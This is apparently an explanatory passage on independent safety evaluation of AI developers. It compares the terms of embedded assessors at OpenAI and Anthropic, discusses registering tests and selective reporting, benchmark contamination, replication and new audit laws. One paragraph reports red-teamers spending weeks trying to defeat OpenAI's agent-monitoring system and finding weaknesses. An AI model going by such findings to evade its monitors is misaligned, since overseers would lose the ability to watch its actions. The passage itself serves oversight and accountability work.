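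OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
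| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Comparable to risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | A handful of models, selected safety tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
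| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| May the evaluator comment on cuts? | Yes | Yes, if they affected its conclusions | Yes |

Transluce does not take payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", but it can ask for more and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. This safeguard helps readers judge whether a result is missing because of the evaluator's choice or the company's.

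METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one training run, though it is the largest of its kind so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers of a drug trial would expect to learn of such a relationship, though it doesn't show that Goodfire will be lenient.

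Critics said these arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

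Employees may also be reluctant to talk to assessors. While OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with assessors, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report, says that two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell assessors.

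Even limited access can lead to useful findings. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses, which an outsider could not have done with the public product. But as thezvi notes, none of the four new assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

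### Registering tests and reporting all of them

Registration would help readers most if a developer commissions several outside evaluations and can choose which to publish. Suppose that half of new systems are safe and that an evaluator reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. If a company commissions one evaluation and it is favourable, there is a 90% chance that the system is safe. Now suppose it commissions *N* evaluations, with independent errors, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. The chance becomes

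$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{favourable report})=\frac{1-0.1^N}{(1-0.1^N)+(1-0.9^N)}$$

It is 79% with three evaluations and 61% with ten, which is only a little better than a coin toss. A public register of all ten evaluations would let readers see that nine reports were missing.

Registering a developer's internal tests would be much harder than registering drug trials. A drug trial takes months or years and needs approval from an ethics committee, so it leaves records outside the company. A developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, and may run it on hundreds of intermediate versions of a model for ordinary engineering reasons. It could also run a test, register it afterwards and then report a second run. To prevent this, someone else would have to hold the questions until after registration.

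*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more workable kind of registration. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Before testing, it would record the question, the exact version of the system, its methods and the evidence it needs. It would have to justify later changes and separate planned tests from exploratory ones. Readers could then compare the record with the final report to check for outcome switching, as Chan and colleagues did with trial protocols. Someone would still have to make that comparison, which medical journals often failed to do.

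OpenAI's playbook asks for some of the same details in the final report, including the number of attempts, the harness and the computing budget. It does not ask evaluators to register their plans, and its reporting list does not include who could have blocked publication.

Full reporting is harder to check in AI than in medicine because no regulator keeps general records on AI systems like the FDA's records on drugs. Turner and colleagues used the FDA's records to find unpublished antidepressant trials, but nobody outside the AI companies can say what share of unfavourable tests the companies publish. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees the company independently of its management, but it is still part of the OpenAI organisation, and outside researchers cannot search its files for unpublished results.

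Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a separate oversight body would receive every full report, and the public would get a shorter statement of the result and its limits. If a developer withheld evidence, the evaluator could conclude that it had too little evidence to judge the system. The developer would gain nothing by refusing access, provided that customers and regulators treated that conclusion as a problem. An arbitrator could also order the developer to hand over information.

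### Opening the data and repeating the test

Regulators can publish a clinical study report without changing the disease or the drug. But if a test owner publishes all of a benchmark's questions and answers, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will mean less. OpenAI's playbook therefore recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, although this makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the test.

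A partial solution is to publish some questions, let independent researchers inspect the rest in confidence, and release everything when the test is retired. Developers can also publish the model's full attempts at released questions, so readers can see whether it solved the problem or found a shortcut. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, even a retired test may be unsafe to publish.

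AI models also change more often than drugs. Prozac has the same active ingredient as it did in the 1980s, so old trials of it are still relevant. An AI developer may replace a model within months, or change its tools and safeguards without renaming it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that evaluators should review it after an update. A developer that advertises an old safety result for a new version would be like a drug company using a trial of one drug to sell a different one.

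Outsiders have one large advantage over independent medical researchers, because they can often repeat a test on a released model for a tiny fraction of the cost of a drug trial and without any risk to patients. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own FrontierMath test and measured a score of about 10%, well below the 25% or so that OpenAI had announced in December. The gap showed that users could not expect the advertised result from the released model. It is not evidence of cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, the earlier test may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

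Independently repeating a test is much less useful for judging a system that a company has not yet released, or never will. Outsiders also can't repeat a test if the developer has withdrawn the model, if only the developer has the version without safeguards, or if the terms of service prohibit benchmarking. Independent repetition is therefore more useful for checking claims about ordinary performance than for checking safety claims that depend on internal information.

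### Choosing the evaluator and the new audit laws

A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing who does it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund to separate the company that pays from the people who evaluate it. If a company and its evaluator disagreed about a finding, the fund's administrator would choose another team to examine it. The proposal resembles Marcia Angell's for independent drug trials. A fund would not solve every problem, because there are few qualified evaluators and many of them share professional and social circles with the developers' staff. Kalkar and several of her colleagues also work for organisations that evaluate AI and would benefit from a larger market for evaluations. They acknowledge that much of the necessary system does not yet exist.

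Illinois has gone furthest in making independent checks compulsory. Its law SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have an annual outside audit covering catastrophic risks, starting in 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, however, the law does not name an authority to decide who qualifies. Much will depend on what counts as financial independence, for example whether an auditor can sell the developer other services or expect to be hired again.

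Unlike the trials that support a drug's approval, an annual audit may come after a developer has released a model, or even replaced it. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. With SB 813 in September, California created an official designation for independent verification organisations but did not require developers to use one.

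Until the Illinois audits begin, the main arrangements for outside access remain voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord that several AI companies signed in September. That accord calls for independent assessment, but a company breaks no law if it narrows an evaluator's access or ends a pilot.
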